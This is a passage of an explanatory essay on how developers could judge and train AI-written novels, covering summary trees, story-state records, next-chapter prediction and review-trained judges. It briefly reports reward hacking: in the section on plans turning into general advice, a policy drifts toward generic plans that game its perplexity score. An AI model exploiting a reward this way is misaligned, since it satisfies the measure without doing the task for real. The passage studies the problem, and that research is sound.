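Using the verdicts to train a reward model avoids these weights, but the reward model may misjudge the new policy's writing. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that even unlimited comparisons of old text may not prevent this. If the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, training produces the approximation that best fits the old text. A reward model trained on novels with abrupt endings may learn to score longer endings higher, which works until the policy's endings become too long. The researchers interpret overoptimisation as a result of this mismatch between the old text and the new.

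*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reduced the problem without collecting more human judgements. After each round of policy training, the researchers adapted the reward model to new responses from the policy, and the policy improved faster. For novels, this would save a great deal of reading, but it can't reveal a preference that readers have not yet expressed.

A judge's scores can stay reliable as a policy changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), an automated judge scored a small model's answers over 100 steps of training. Its average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the model's true accuracy throughout, and the model did not learn to exploit it. An answer key for all 25,600 answers made it possible to measure this. To check a judge of novels the same way, a developer would need people to read the new novels, which would take at least another 8 days.

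## Collecting judgements on parts of a book

If full readings cost too much, a developer can split the task into parts small enough for a person to judge, which researchers call decomposition. Wu and colleagues tried this on a large scale in 2021, when they trained GPT-3 to summarise novels. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, roughly 1,500 words, so it could not have read a whole novel at once anyway. Some newer models can, but decomposition still saves human evaluators time.

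### How the summary tree works

A program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, which gave about 200 passages for an average book. The model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group in at most 192 tokens, which left about 20 summaries. The program grouped those up to eight at a time for the model to summarise, and they repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. That usually took four levels of summarising.

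A passage from the middle of a novel can be hard to follow on its own, so the model also received as many summaries of earlier parts of the book as would fit.

People judged one point in the tree at a time. At the bottom, they read a passage and chose between two summaries of it. Higher up, they read a group of summaries and chose between two summaries of the group, without consulting the book. They were told to judge a summary only against the text the model had summarised. Suppose the summary of the scene with Anna's letter left out that she can't read. Someone judging the next level up would not count the omission as a fault, because they could not know about it.

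Each score trained the model only on the summary that received it, not on other summaries in the tree. A score therefore never covered more than 384 tokens, which removes most of the credit assignment problem. But the method assumes that good parts make a good whole.

An average tree has about 225 points that could be judged. At 4 minutes per comparison, including reading, judging them all would take about 15 hours, which is longer than reading the book. Decomposition therefore saves time only if the model can learn from judgements on a small share of the points and do well on the rest.

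### Results on whole books

The test used the 40 popular books from 2020, which GPT-3 had not seen in training. The readers gave 6 out of 7 to just over 5% of the best model's summaries and 5 out of 7 to just over 15%. According to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), summaries written by people averaged about 6. Most of the model's summaries fell well short of that.

The most encouraging result was that a model trained on only the start of each book summarised whole books about as well as one trained on the entire tree. Its training covered the first 10 to 13 passages and the summary that joined them, which is 6,000 to 8,000 tokens, or about a twentieth of an average book.

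The main argument for decomposition is that a longer book gives the model more tasks without requiring a new kind of human judgement. Every task in the tree turns a short text into a shorter one, and a book eight times as long needs only about one more level. If writing worked the same way, a developer could train a model to write very long novels using only judgements of short passages.

But the same result also means that judgements from the rest of the tree added little. The last large model that Wu and colleagues trained on the whole tree was worse at every level than the one before it. They could not explain this or rule out a bug, but one of their suggestions was that poor summaries lower in the tree had made the comparisons higher up less reliable.

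### What the summaries lost

Ratings of whole-book summaries were significantly lower than ratings at any single level of the tree. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from one level to the next. If each level kept, say, 90% of the important facts it received, four levels would keep only about 66% (0.9⁴), but someone who saw only one level would think the model was doing well.

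The summaries also tended to read as lists of events. The most common complaint was that the model confused characters and attributed one person's actions to another. It also missed the point of some books, and one summary of Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

Some mistakes came from where the program had cut the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal.

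Details that matter only later, such as a clue in a mystery, are harder to deal with. Resentment between two characters may also build up through dozens of small signs, each too slight to include in a summary of its chapter. Collecting more judgements wouldn't help, because a careful person would approve of leaving such details out at each point in the tree.

This problem seems to be worst for fiction. Only six of the 40 books were nonfiction, but they ranked first, second, fourth, fifth, seventh and eleventh by the average rating of the models' summaries.

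Wu and colleagues wanted people judging the upper levels to be able to check the original text, perhaps by asking a model questions about it. They left this for later, partly because GPT-3 could take in so little text. Checking would help when a summary is confusing or contradicts itself, but it would help less when the summary leaves out something like Anna's illiteracy, because judges would have no reason to check.

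### Judging a novel as the model writes it

Writing a book usually means expanding a premise into an outline and then into chapters and scenes, whereas summarising shrinks a finished book. A developer can ask for comparisons at each stage of the writing.

An outline is quick to judge and easy to change. If a novel of about 100,000 words takes 12 hours to read, a 3,000-word outline takes about 20 minutes. The reader can see whether a subplot goes nowhere or the ending depends on a coincidence, and the model can correct either before it writes any prose. But a good outline can still lead to a bad novel. In Elkins's terms, a reader of the outline can judge whether the ending seems inevitable, but can't easily judge whether it would surprise a reader of the novel. Outlines also lack the facts that a model invents as it writes, which could easily include Anna's illiteracy.

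People can judge prose, dialogue and pacing from a single chapter. If a novel of 40 chapters takes 12 hours to read, one chapter takes 18 minutes and a pair takes 36. At $20 an hour, ten thousand comparisons of chapters would cost $120,000, a fortieth of the cost for whole novels. A developer could also get the judgement on a pair within an hour instead of after 8 days, and so could make dozens of successive corrections in a month.

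A judge who is given only chapter 30 doesn't know the rest of the book, and reading chapters 1 to 29 first takes almost as long as reading the whole novel. A summary is shorter but may omit the detail that matters. A model that writes one chapter at a time from a summary has the same problem.

### Keeping a record of the story

*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, from September 2026, tests a structured record as an alternative to a summary. Its system, NSTAgent, consists of prompts and tools for an existing language model and requires no training. The model first writes an outline, which it can't change later. It then writes each chapter from the outline and a record with three parts:

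- **Characters:** where each one is, along with their goals, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition.
- **Past events:** things that have happened and may matter later, unless the outline already includes them.
- **Future requirements:** whatever the story still owes the reader, such as the answer to a question or the payoff of a clue.

After each chapter, the model replaces the entries for characters who have changed, adds new events and requirements, and removes the requirements it has met. It doesn't automatically receive the earlier chapters, but it can search them, reread them and correct mistakes in them. If Anna's entry includes the fact that she can't read, the model sees this when it writes the diary scene.

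The researchers compared this with a rolling summary, in which the same kind of model works from the same outline but rewrites a summary of the story after every chapter. Facts can change when the model rewrites the summary. In one story, a Dr Vale gives her year of birth as 1961. This became "approximately 1963" in a later summary, and near the end of the story her date of birth is 6 February 1963.

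### Counting the contradictions

To measure the difference, the researchers adapted ConStory-Bench, the test that *Lost in Stories* introduced. It consists of 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. An automated judge looks for 19 types of error, including muddled dates, changed names and skills that come and go without explanation, which would cover Anna's reading. It has to quote the conflicting passages. The result is the consistency error density:

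number of errors ÷ (number of words ÷ 10,000)

A story of 12,000 words with 9 errors has a density of 7.5.

*Lost in Stories* also compared its automated checker with people, using 200 model-written stories that contained 1,000 deliberate errors. The checker found 55% of the errors, while two professional web novelists who read the stories in full found 17.1%. The novelists were paid $1 a story and finished all 200 within two days, which leaves about 6 minutes a story even with ten-hour days. Slower readers would probably find more, but the result suggests that paying people to read quickly is a poor way to find contradictions.

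The NSTAgent study used a different automated judge and mostly counted errors in the last 10,000 words, so the densities in the two studies can't be compared. The best model in *Lost in Stories* had a density of 0.113, while the densities in the table below are all above 6. The table shows the average density for two models, one from DeepSeek and one from OpenAI.

| Words in the story | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, record | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, record |
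|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.17 | 6.39 | 6.65 | 6.83 |
| 20,000 | 10.92 | 8.35 | 8.97 | 7.70 |
| 50,000 | 11.46 | 8.91 | 9.10 | 7.69 |
| 100,000 | 11.82 | 7.24 | 9.37 | 7.22 |

At 100,000 words, the record reduced the density by 39% for the DeepSeek model and 23% for GPT-5.6 Luna. It made no real difference for GPT-5.6 Luna at 10,000 words, probably because a summary can hold most of what matters in a short story. The tools for rereading and correcting earlier chapters also helped. In DeepSeek's 20,000-word stories, removing the record raised the density from 8.35 to 9.40, and removing only these tools raised it to 9.79.

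The record did less to reduce dropped plot threads. At 100,000 words, their density fell from 1.18 to 0.85 for DeepSeek but only from 1.94 to 1.90 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Listing a promise to the reader doesn't guarantee that the model will keep it, or keep it well.

A record can also preserve a mistake. In one horror story written by GPT-5.6 Luna, a Bishop Armitage became Bishop Haldane a few chapters in. The model entered the new name in the record, and the old one never appeared again. The system doesn't automatically compare new entries with the earlier chapters, and the model rarely searched them.

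These improvements required no new human judgements, but no person checked the results either. Generating a 100,000-word story with the DeepSeek model cost $1.32, while one full reading at $20 an hour costs $240. To test the automated judge, the researchers inserted 120 obvious contradictions into stories. The judge flagged all of them, even when 100,000 words separated the conflicting statements, but it also flagged a quarter of the inserted passages that had no contradiction. False alarms like these could affect both systems, so they probably don't explain the whole gap, but the true number of errors is uncertain.

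This weakens the bottleneck claim for contradictions only, because a developer can apparently prevent many of them by giving the model better notes. Many remain, though, and even a book without any could be dull. The study provides little evidence about whether an ending feels earned.

### Training on single chapters

In a smaller experiment, the same researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-4B, to write chapters and keep the record. They prepared the openings of stories planned at 10,000 to 100,000 words, and the policy wrote the next chapter. It wrote eight versions each time, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. Three automated judges scored the chapter's consistency with earlier chapters, its writing and the accuracy of the update to the record, each from 0 to 1. The reward was

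½ × (consistency + writing) ÷ 2 + ½ × record

A chapter with scores of 0.8 for consistency, 0.6 for writing and 0.9 for the record would earn a reward of 0.8. The reward was zero if a chapter missed its target length by more than 20% or the model failed to update the record.

After 48 steps of training, the density of errors in new 10,000-word stories had fallen from 15.6 to 12.1, and the average writing score had risen from 4.8 to 5.2 out of 10. Most of the improvement came in the last 16 steps. The researchers tested only 20 prompts, trained the model once, and make no claim about longer stories. Automated judges from the same company supplied both the rewards and the final scores.

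The experiment gives an idea of how many judgements such training needs. With 32 story openings per step and eight versions for each, the policy wrote 12,288 chapters. If the four planned lengths came up equally often, these chapters contain about as much text as 210 novels of 100,000 words. People could read it all once in about 2,500 hours, which would cost $50,000 at $20 an hour. Checking each chapter against the earlier ones would take much longer, but many developers could afford to have people judge the writing alone.

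Training on one chapter at a time avoids dividing a single score among 40 chapters. But if chapter 3 plants a clue for chapter 30, the model gets its reward for chapter 3 before anyone knows whether the clue will be resolved. The score for the record helps a little, because it rewards the model for noting that the clue still has to be resolved. The model also practised only the first ten chapters of each story. The tenth chapter ends a 10,000-word story, but a 100,000-word story has 30 more, so the model never practised ending a long book.

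### Whether scores on parts predict a full reader's verdict

Chapter judgements can replace full readings only if full readers usually prefer the novels with the better chapters. To test this, a developer could generate pairs of novels, have some people judge the chapters separately and others read both novels in full, then measure how often a full reader prefers the novel with the higher chapter scores. Guessing would match a full reader's choice 50% of the time. If full readers agree with each other 80% of the time, as readers did about summaries, even a perfect method would match any one reader only about 89% of the time.

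Both novels in a pair should come from the same policy and the same prompt. Chapter scores would probably separate a good policy from a bad one quite easily, since the bad one writes worse chapters throughout. But training requires telling apart drafts by the same policy, which may be equally well written but differ in whether chapter 30 contradicts chapter 3. Full readings of 200 pairs would cost $96,000. If the chapter scores agreed with the readers on 75% of these pairs, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points.

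The study by Wu and colleagues offers some direct evidence, though about summaries. Scores on the parts overstated the quality of the whole, since ratings for full books were lower. The scores were more useful for identifying the best version of a model. For example, the researchers tried three settings for how much randomness the models used in choosing words. For the smaller model trained only on demonstrations, the setting that worked best on passages also worked best on whole books. Ratings of the parts also showed that the last large model was worse than its predecessor, which readers of the whole books later confirmed.

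That is encouraging, because reinforcement learning depends on which output scores higher, not on how high the scores are. But the choice of parts can matter. The best model trained on the whole tree was worse than the model trained on the start of each book at the lower levels and better at the higher ones, yet their whole-book summaries were about equally good. Someone who tested only passages would have wrongly concluded that the model trained on the start of each book wrote better whole-book summaries. These comparisons were also between different models or settings, which are easier to tell apart than two drafts by the same policy.

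An experiment with research reports by Xu, Hao and colleagues suggests the same, since people slightly preferred whole reports written by the model trained on section scores. But a four-section report has far fewer long-range connections than a novel.

*Lost in Stories* found that inconsistencies of style, such as a sudden change of viewpoint, had almost no correlation with errors about facts, time or character across the stories it tested. A consistent style in a chapter is therefore weak evidence that the plot is consistent.

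### Choosing what people should read

The best unit to judge depends partly on how far apart the two halves of a contradiction tend to be. In *Lost in Stories*, the average distance was 4.7% of the story for confusions of viewpoint, about 23% for changed names, 30% for conflicting dates and 31% for conflicting geography. In a novel of 40 chapters, 4.7% is less than two chapters and 30% is 12. But the stories were mostly under 10,000 words, so 30% was usually at most about 3,000 words, roughly the length of one chapter in a long novel. Judges reading two or three consecutive chapters would catch many of the errors in a novel if the distances in words are similar, but few if the distances grow in proportion to the book's length. The study's results don't show which is true of novels.

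A judge can also read the story's record before comparing two versions of a chapter. One story of 110,700 words had a final record of about 18,500 words, a sixth of its length. Reading that record would take about 2 hours. Ten thousand comparisons made this way would cost $520,000, about a ninth of the cost of comparing whole novels.

The table assumes scenes of 1,000 words, chapters of 2,500 words and the same reading pace as before.

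| What the person compares | Reading time | Faults they can find | Faults they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two outlines | 40 minutes | Missing causes, abandoned subplots, endings that rely on coincidence | Flat prose, contradictions that arise in the writing |
| Two versions of a scene | 15 minutes | Clumsy sentences, stilted dialogue, confused viewpoint | Poor pacing, repetition between scenes |
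| Two versions of a chapter | 36 minutes | Poor pacing, aimless scenes, contradictions within the chapter | Contradictions with other chapters |
| Two versions of a chapter, plus the record | 2.6 hours | Contradictions with recorded facts, forgotten promises | Contradictions with facts missing from the record |
| Two novels | 24 hours | Unearned endings, themes that never develop, repetition across the book | Small contradictions far apart |

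A developer with a limited budget should probably start by collecting judgements on outlines, because a structural fault is cheapest to correct before the model has written 100,000 words around it. Having people compare chapters is a cost-effective way to judge prose and pacing. Paying people to find contradictions is expensive, so it makes sense to have software search for them and a person check the two passages it quotes, which takes a minute or two.

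Endings are the hardest part to judge without reading the whole book. Reading only the record and the last three chapters would take a judge about 3 hours instead of 12. But the record lists the unresolved clues, so the judge would start the ending already knowing which details matter. Someone who had read the whole novel might have forgotten the dull dinner party until the murderer's name reminded them of it.

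## Using published books as the training target

Before a publisher releases a novel, its author and editors have usually read all of it several times and corrected many of the faults they found. A developer can train a model to produce the published text and so benefit from that work without paying anyone to read the book again.

### Predicting the next chapter

In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) trained models on a task they call next-chapter prediction. The model receives information about a real novel and writes a plan for the next chapter. It gets a reward if the plan makes the actual chapter easier to predict.

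The story information is about 6,400 tokens long on average and has five parts:

- a sketch of the whole story, including events still to come
- a summary of the chapters so far
- descriptions of the three main characters, based on the chapters so far
- the full text of the previous chapter
- a synopsis of the next chapter, about 150 tokens long.

The chapter summaries came from SuperSummary, a study-guide website, and another language model condensed them into the sketch and the summary of earlier chapters.

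The policy reasons about this material and finishes with a plan. A frozen copy of the original model, the story generator, then calculates how probable it finds each token of the author's chapter, first with only the story information and then with the plan as well. The measure is perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token | preceding text))

Here N is the number of tokens in the chapter and p is the probability that the generator gives each one. If it gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. A lower perplexity means that the text is easier to predict. The plan's score is the percentage by which it lowers the perplexity:

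improvement = (1 − PPL with the plan ÷ PPL without the plan) × 100

Suppose that in the published version of Anna's story, her granddaughter reads her the diary. For simplicity, consider only the four words "her granddaughter read it" and treat each as a token. Without a plan, the generator gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, whose fourth root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. A good plan includes the facts that Anna can't read and that her granddaughter will help. If this raises the probability of "granddaughter" to 1/4, the perplexity falls to 3.36, an improvement of 16%.

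Improvements measured across a whole real chapter are much smaller, because a plan makes most of its words only slightly easier to predict. Gurung and Lapata gave no reward for an improvement in perplexity under 0.05%, 0.5 for one from 0.05% to 1%, 0.9 for one from 1% to 2%, and 1 for anything higher. Lowering the perplexity from 12 to 11.8, for example, is an improvement of 1.7% and gets a reward of 0.9. Over a chapter of 2,500 tokens, even a 1% improvement makes the author's exact text about 80 billion times as probable.

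A score with four possible values carries at most 2 bits of information, little more than a reader's verdict. But the generator can produce the score without a human reader, so the policy can try many plans for the same chapter, and in these experiments it wrote 16 at a time.

### What the judges preferred

The data came from 30 novels published around 2024 or later, averaging 139,000 tokens each. Twenty-two supplied 1,004 chapters for training, and four supplied the chapters for the final test. The policies were versions of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

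Before training, the larger model's plans made the real chapters 0.06% harder to predict on average. After training, its plans made the chapters in the test books easier to predict, with average improvements ranging from 0.60% for historical fiction to 1.68% for science fiction.

To test whether this improved the writing, Gurung and Lapata had the story generator write chapters from the plans. They recruited people who worked in creative writing to compare these with chapters produced in other ways. The judges read the story information and two versions of a chapter, but not the book, and took 30 minutes on average. They made 20 comparisons for each pair of methods.

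For the 7-billion-parameter model, the judges preferred chapters written from the trained model's plans to chapters written without a plan by 13 to 4, with no preference in the other three cases. They also preferred the chapters from the trained model's plans to chapters from an untrained model's plans, by 11 to 6. The second comparison is the fairest test of the training, but its result is weak because judges choosing at random would have favored the trained model's plans in at least 11 of the 17 decisions about one time in six.

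Judges preferred text written with trained plans to text written without a plan in about 80% of decisions on creativity and on language, but in only 53% on plot and 47% on characters. This is surprising, because one would expect better planning to help most with plot. The pattern may be due to chance with so few comparisons, but the results provide little evidence that the training reduced plot faults.

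The smaller model gained less, winning 53% of overall decisions against writing without a plan. In early tests, judges always preferred the author's chapter to a model's.

Gurung and Lapata also tried the most direct use of the books, training the generator to imitate the 1,004 chapters themselves. The model often repeated itself, and the judges preferred the chapters from trained plans by 18 to 2. Twenty-two books are very few for this kind of training, so a larger collection might have worked better.

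### When plans turn into general advice

A model can learn to exploit the score even though it comes from a real author's chapter. Gurung and Lapata thought the score robust enough to set β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, at only 0.000001. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, a December 2025 follow-up by Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, found that the policy had drifted towards generic remarks that would suit almost any chapter. One plan for a chapter of Liz Moore's *The God of the Woods* repeatedly predicted that the chapter would leave the reader eager to know what happens next.

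Their solution was to subtract part of the improvement that the same plan gives on a random chapter from another book:

reward = improvement on the real next chapter − 0.5 × improvement on the other chapter

A plan that improves the prediction of the real chapter by 1.2% and has no effect on the prediction of the other chapter scores 1.2. General advice that improves both predictions by 1.2% scores only 0.6. With this change, the variety of words in the plans (different words divided by total words) roughly tripled.

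The main purpose of the follow-up was to reduce the computation needed for reasoning. A model normally reasons by writing every step in words. In latent reasoning, it replaces some of those steps with lists of numbers that it feeds back into itself without turning them into text. The method, LiteReason, lets the model switch between written and latent reasoning. On next-chapter prediction, it achieved 69% of the gain from ordinary reinforcement learning, while its reasoning averaged 193 tokens instead of 721. In another round of human comparisons, ordinary reinforcement learning did best overall and LiteReason came second.

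Gurung and colleagues went through the training chapters 20 times and sampled eight plans per chapter each time, for a total of about 160,000 plans. Having people read a chapter written from each plan, at 12 hours per 100,000 words, would take about 35,000 hours and cost about $700,000 at $20 an hour. The score avoids this expense, but the generic plans show that someone still has to check what it rewards.

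The same study also trained models to detect the artificial continuity errors that Ahuja and colleagues had put into short stories. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 57% to 89%, and LiteReason reached 87%. With an added penalty for long answers, LiteReason reached 94% with answers of only six tokens. That is suspiciously little reasoning for finding a contradiction, so the detector may have learned to recognise the style of the language model that rewrote the flawed stories.

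### From a prompt to a whole book

Next-chapter prediction trains a model to plan. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to write the entire book. The team, from the company Pageshift Entertainment, used about 6,000 public-domain books from Project Gutenberg, an online library.

Language models first divided each finished book's chapters into scenes, summarised each scene, and scored it from 0 to 100 on seven features, such as action, dialogue and pacing. They combined the scene summaries into chapter summaries, then used those to describe the book's story arcs, characters, world and style. Finally, they wrote a prompt that a user might have given to request such a book.

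Training runs in the opposite direction. From the prompt, the model learns to produce the plan of the book, then the first chapter, then a plan and the text for each later chapter. This is supervised training, in which the model learns to predict every token after the prompt. Each book therefore serves as a demonstration, and there is no single score to divide among its chapters. The examples total 649 million tokens, about 60% of them the authors' own text and 39% plans.

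Zierstek and colleagues started with a 14-billion-parameter version of Mistral AI's Ministral 3. For their main evaluation of writing quality, they compared their model's first chapters for 360 new prompts with those of two leading models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They consider language models unable to tell good fiction from bad, so they used them only to extract specific information from each chapter. Fixed rules then determined whether the chapter passed each of seven tests based on theories of narrative. Their model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven tests and Claude Opus 4.8 on four. One of its biggest advantages was in leaving a mystery open at the end of the chapter, which it did 32% of the time, compared with under 8% for each of the others.

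These results don't show that readers would prefer the chapters, since the company chose the tests and the scores didn't include readers' opinions. They also provide little evidence about whole books, because an open question in chapter 1 is a strength only if the book later answers it.

The researchers did check later chapters against their plans. On a scale where 100% means the chapter follows its plan completely, the average fell from 73% for chapter 1 to 51% for the last chapter tested, which they consider too low for reliable book-length writing. Very long texts also end in repetition that the model can't recover from, so it can't consistently produce complete books at the greatest length used in training.

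### Whether assistant training makes fiction generic

Zierstek and colleagues explain the weakness of AI fiction differently from the bottleneck claim. Developers train assistants to be honest, direct and helpful, but a novelist needs characters who lie, narrators who mislead and answers that arrive late. Zierstek and colleagues argue that this training makes models explain too much and resolve conflicts too soon. They therefore started from a base model, which has had only the first stage of training, on ordinary text.

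Their result on open mysteries fits this explanation, which resembles Elkins's suggestion that preference training discourages conflict. But their model differs from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in several ways, including its training on thousands of novels and its planning before it writes. A better test would train the base and assistant versions of the same model on the same books and have readers compare the results. The base model also had some assistant habits. After training on novels, it still answered about half the questions correctly on a school mathematics test when given instructions, so the researchers suspected that its original training data had included instructions and answers.

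Gurung and Lapata's experiment suggests that assistant training can't be the whole problem. Their story generator was an assistant model, and judges preferred its chapters when it had a plan, even though the generator was unchanged. Judges still preferred the published chapters every time, which left a large gap for other causes to explain.

Even if the diagnosis is right, human feedback could still be useful. Someone reading for pleasure might reward a chapter for withholding the murderer's name, and a developer could train on that preference. The bottleneck claim would then narrow to a shortage of judgements from people reading for pleasure.

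### Why a likely chapter may not be a good one

Both methods assume that a model that is better at predicting good books will also be better at writing them. Gurung and Lapata tested this by comparing the improvement score with 60 of the judges' preferences. The correlation was 0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The score is therefore somewhat useful for choosing between plans, but it often doesn't match a person's preference.

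Perplexity gives every token the same weight, so a plan can lower it by helping to predict names and places, even if the plan contains no good ideas. After training, about 70% of the three-word sequences in the larger model's reasoning also appeared in the story information, up from 39% before. The model probably learned partly to repeat the right parts of that information.

The author's choice is also only one of many that could work. A plan in which the schoolteacher reads Anna the diary may lead to a better chapter than the published one, but it will probably score badly because the published chapter is about the granddaughter. A human judge could recognise its quality. The synopsis reduces this problem by giving the policy a rough outline of what should happen, but the policy then gets less practice at deciding that itself.

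A more serious difficulty is that the model always practises continuing the author's text. In both next-chapter prediction and prompt-to-book training, each chapter follows what the author wrote. When the model writes its own book, each chapter follows text it wrote itself, including any mistakes. This may be partly why the Pageshift model follows its plans less closely in later chapters, although the growing length of the text could have the same effect.

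Training the model to continue from its own chapters would be the obvious remedy, but published books can't supply the target. Suppose that in the model's chapter 3, Anna reads the bank's letter herself. The author's chapter 4 is no longer the right continuation, because in it she still trusts the neighbour's figures. A developer would need a reader or an automated judge to decide what should come next.

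### How many books there are to learn from

The 22 training novels gave about 46 usable chapters each, so a few thousand novels would give well over 100,000. But the books should be ones the model hasn't already seen, and Gurung and Lapata chose recent books to reduce that chance. A model that has memorised a chapter can predict the text without a plan, so the score is a poor measure of the plan's quality. A developer using a newer model therefore needs newer books.

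Newer books are usually under copyright. Gurung and Lapata bought the books they used, but could not publish the dataset or the trained models. Zierstek and colleagues avoided this problem by using public-domain books, and released both their dataset and their model. However, their model learned its prose from older fiction, while most of the test prompts were for modern stories.

Quality also limits the supply of suitable books, because a model trained by imitation learns to reproduce dull chapters as well as brilliant ones. Gurung and Lapata selected novels partly for popularity and critical acclaim, and readers' ratings could help a developer select published books on a larger scale.

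### Which global faults this training can correct

Published novels can teach a model to stay consistent with facts from distant parts of the book, as long as its input includes those facts. If the character description says that Anna can't read, a plan that uses this fact will usually predict the author's chapter better than one that ignores it. The model can't learn this connection if the description omits the fact.

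Published books can also teach a model to prepare for later events, which is hard to teach with judgements of single chapters. A mystery writer includes a dull dinner party because the murderer is there, so the finished book reflects knowledge of what happens later. The model also sees a sketch of the whole plot, so it can be rewarded for planning to put the clue where the writer did.

But that reward may be small. Suppose the clue takes up 20 tokens of a 2,500-token chapter, and a plan doubles the probability of each of them. The perplexity falls by about 0.55%, which earns a reward of 0.5. A plan without the clue would earn the same reward if it made every token in the chapter about 0.6% more likely. The sketch is also under 800 tokens on average, so it may not mention the clue's purpose.

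Neither method can detect when the model contradicts itself between chapters, drops a subplot or writes a scene twice, because the training compares its predictions only with an author's text. Next-chapter prediction also omits endings, because Gurung and Lapata left out the first two and last two chapters of every book. The prompt-to-book training includes endings, except those of the longest books (about 4% of the collection), which the researchers had to cut short. Their model can learn from thousands of novels how authors write a final chapter, but it gets no feedback on whether its own final chapter follows from the book it has just written.

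## Building an automated judge of whole books

Published novels also have reviews from people who have finished them. Yang and Jin collected 340,000 Goodreads reviews of the 600 novels in their dataset, LongStoryEval. If each reviewer spent 12 hours on the book, the reviews represent about 4 million hours of reading, which would cost about $82 million at $20 an hour. A developer can use the reviews to build an automated judge and then apply it to novels that nobody has read.

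### From reviews to training data

Goodreads reviews are informal, and many mix several opinions in one paragraph. Yang and Jin used a language model to pick out each opinion and sort it under one of eight headings: plot, characters, writing, world-building, themes, emotional impact, enjoyment, and whether the book met expectations. Each book also has an average rating from 1 to 5 stars.

People with strong feelings are more likely to write reviews. On average, 31% of the people who gave a book one star also reviewed it, compared with 17% of those who gave it three. Yang and Jin therefore dropped reviews from the training set until the remaining star ratings matched the ratings each book had received overall.

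They also corrected for strict and generous readers:

adjusted rating = (rating − reader's average) ÷ reader's spread × site's spread + site's average

Suppose a strict reader gives a novel 4 stars. This reader's ratings average 3 stars, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much ratings vary) of 1, so the novel is one standard deviation above the reader's average. If ratings across the site average 3.8 stars with a standard deviation of 0.9, the adjusted rating is one standard deviation above that average, or 4.7.

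### Three ways to judge a long book

Many novels are too long for the models Yang and Jin tested, most of which could accept no more than 128,000 tokens. The researchers compared three procedures that avoid this limit.

In one method, the judge model scores each chapter separately, with a summary of the earlier plot for context, and the book's score is the average of its chapter scores. In a second, the model reads the chapters in order and revises a single review and score as it goes. A third method condenses the book into a plot summary, a character analysis and some excerpts that show the style, and the model judges the book from this material alone.

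Averaging can hide a global fault. If the contradiction about Anna's reading lowers the score for chapter 30 from 8 to 4, the average for a 40-chapter book falls by only 0.1. With a running judgement, the model could lower the whole book's score at that point. But Yang and Jin found that a model that judged the early chapters favourably tended to keep doing so even when later chapters had problems, and that bad first impressions also lasted. A summary lets the judge see the whole plot at once, but it helps here only if it mentions that Anna can't read.

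### Comparing a judge's ranking with readers' ratings

Yang and Jin tested the procedures on 150 of the novels by comparing each judge's scores with the books' average ratings. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which considers every possible pair of books:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose readers rank four novels A, B, C, D from best to worst, and a judge ranks them A, C, B, D. The judge puts five of the six possible pairs in the same order as the readers and reverses one, B and C, so tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67. A tau of 1 means the two rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and guessing would give 0 on average.

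If there are no ties, (1 + tau) ÷ 2 gives the share of pairs in the right order. In the example, that is 83%, or five out of six.

The table shows the results for two prompted models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5. The costs and running times are for judging all 150 books five times with GPT-4o. The researchers averaged the five scores for each book because the model's scores often varied between runs.

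| Procedure | Tau, GPT-4o | Tau, DeepSeek-V2.5 | Pairs in the right order, GPT-4o | Cost | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of chapter scores | 0.152 | 0.151 | 58% | $416 | 51 hours |
| Running judgement | 0.109 | 0.116 | 55% | $499 | 71 hours |
| Summary and excerpts | 0.134 | 0.144 | 57% | $94 | 13 hours |

None of these results is much better than guessing, which would get 50% of pairs right. With 150 books, chance alone can move tau by about 0.11 in either direction, so the small gap between averaging and summaries may be due to chance. Summaries more clearly save computation, because a model has to read the book only once to summarise it and all five scores can use the same summary. Yang and Jin also had the models read a whole book and score it in one pass, using only books that fitted within the limit. GPT-4o's tau was then 0.055, or 53% of pairs right.

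Judging a book from a summary cost about 63 cents, while a full reading costs $240, but the judge's low accuracy cancels out most of the saving. A judge that is right 57% of the time provides about 0.013 bits of information per comparison. At $1.25 per pair of books, one bit costs nearly $100, about a tenth of the price of a bit from human readers.

### Training a judge on readers' reviews

To improve on these results, Yang and Jin trained NovelCritique, a model with 8 billion parameters, on the other 450 books. The model learned to write a review followed by a star rating from a book's title, genres, premise, summary and excerpts. The training set contained 176,000 reviews, and training took about 125 hours on four graphics processors.

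NovelCritique's tau was 0.277, so it put 64% of pairs in the right order. It was also more critical. Readers gave the fantasy novel *Remedial Magic* an average of 2.9 stars. GPT-4o called its plot intricate and its storytelling well paced, while NovelCritique found the pace slow and the changes of perspective confusing. Yang and Jin found that prompted models generally focused on a book's strengths and gave good scores to books that readers considered poor. Asking the models for disadvantages as well made their reviews too harsh.

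Some of the improvement may have little to do with the quality of the writing. NovelCritique's input includes the genre and premise, so it could learn which kinds of novel Goodreads users tend to rate highly. That would help it rank published books, but not choose between two drafts of the same story.

### Stronger models and longer novels

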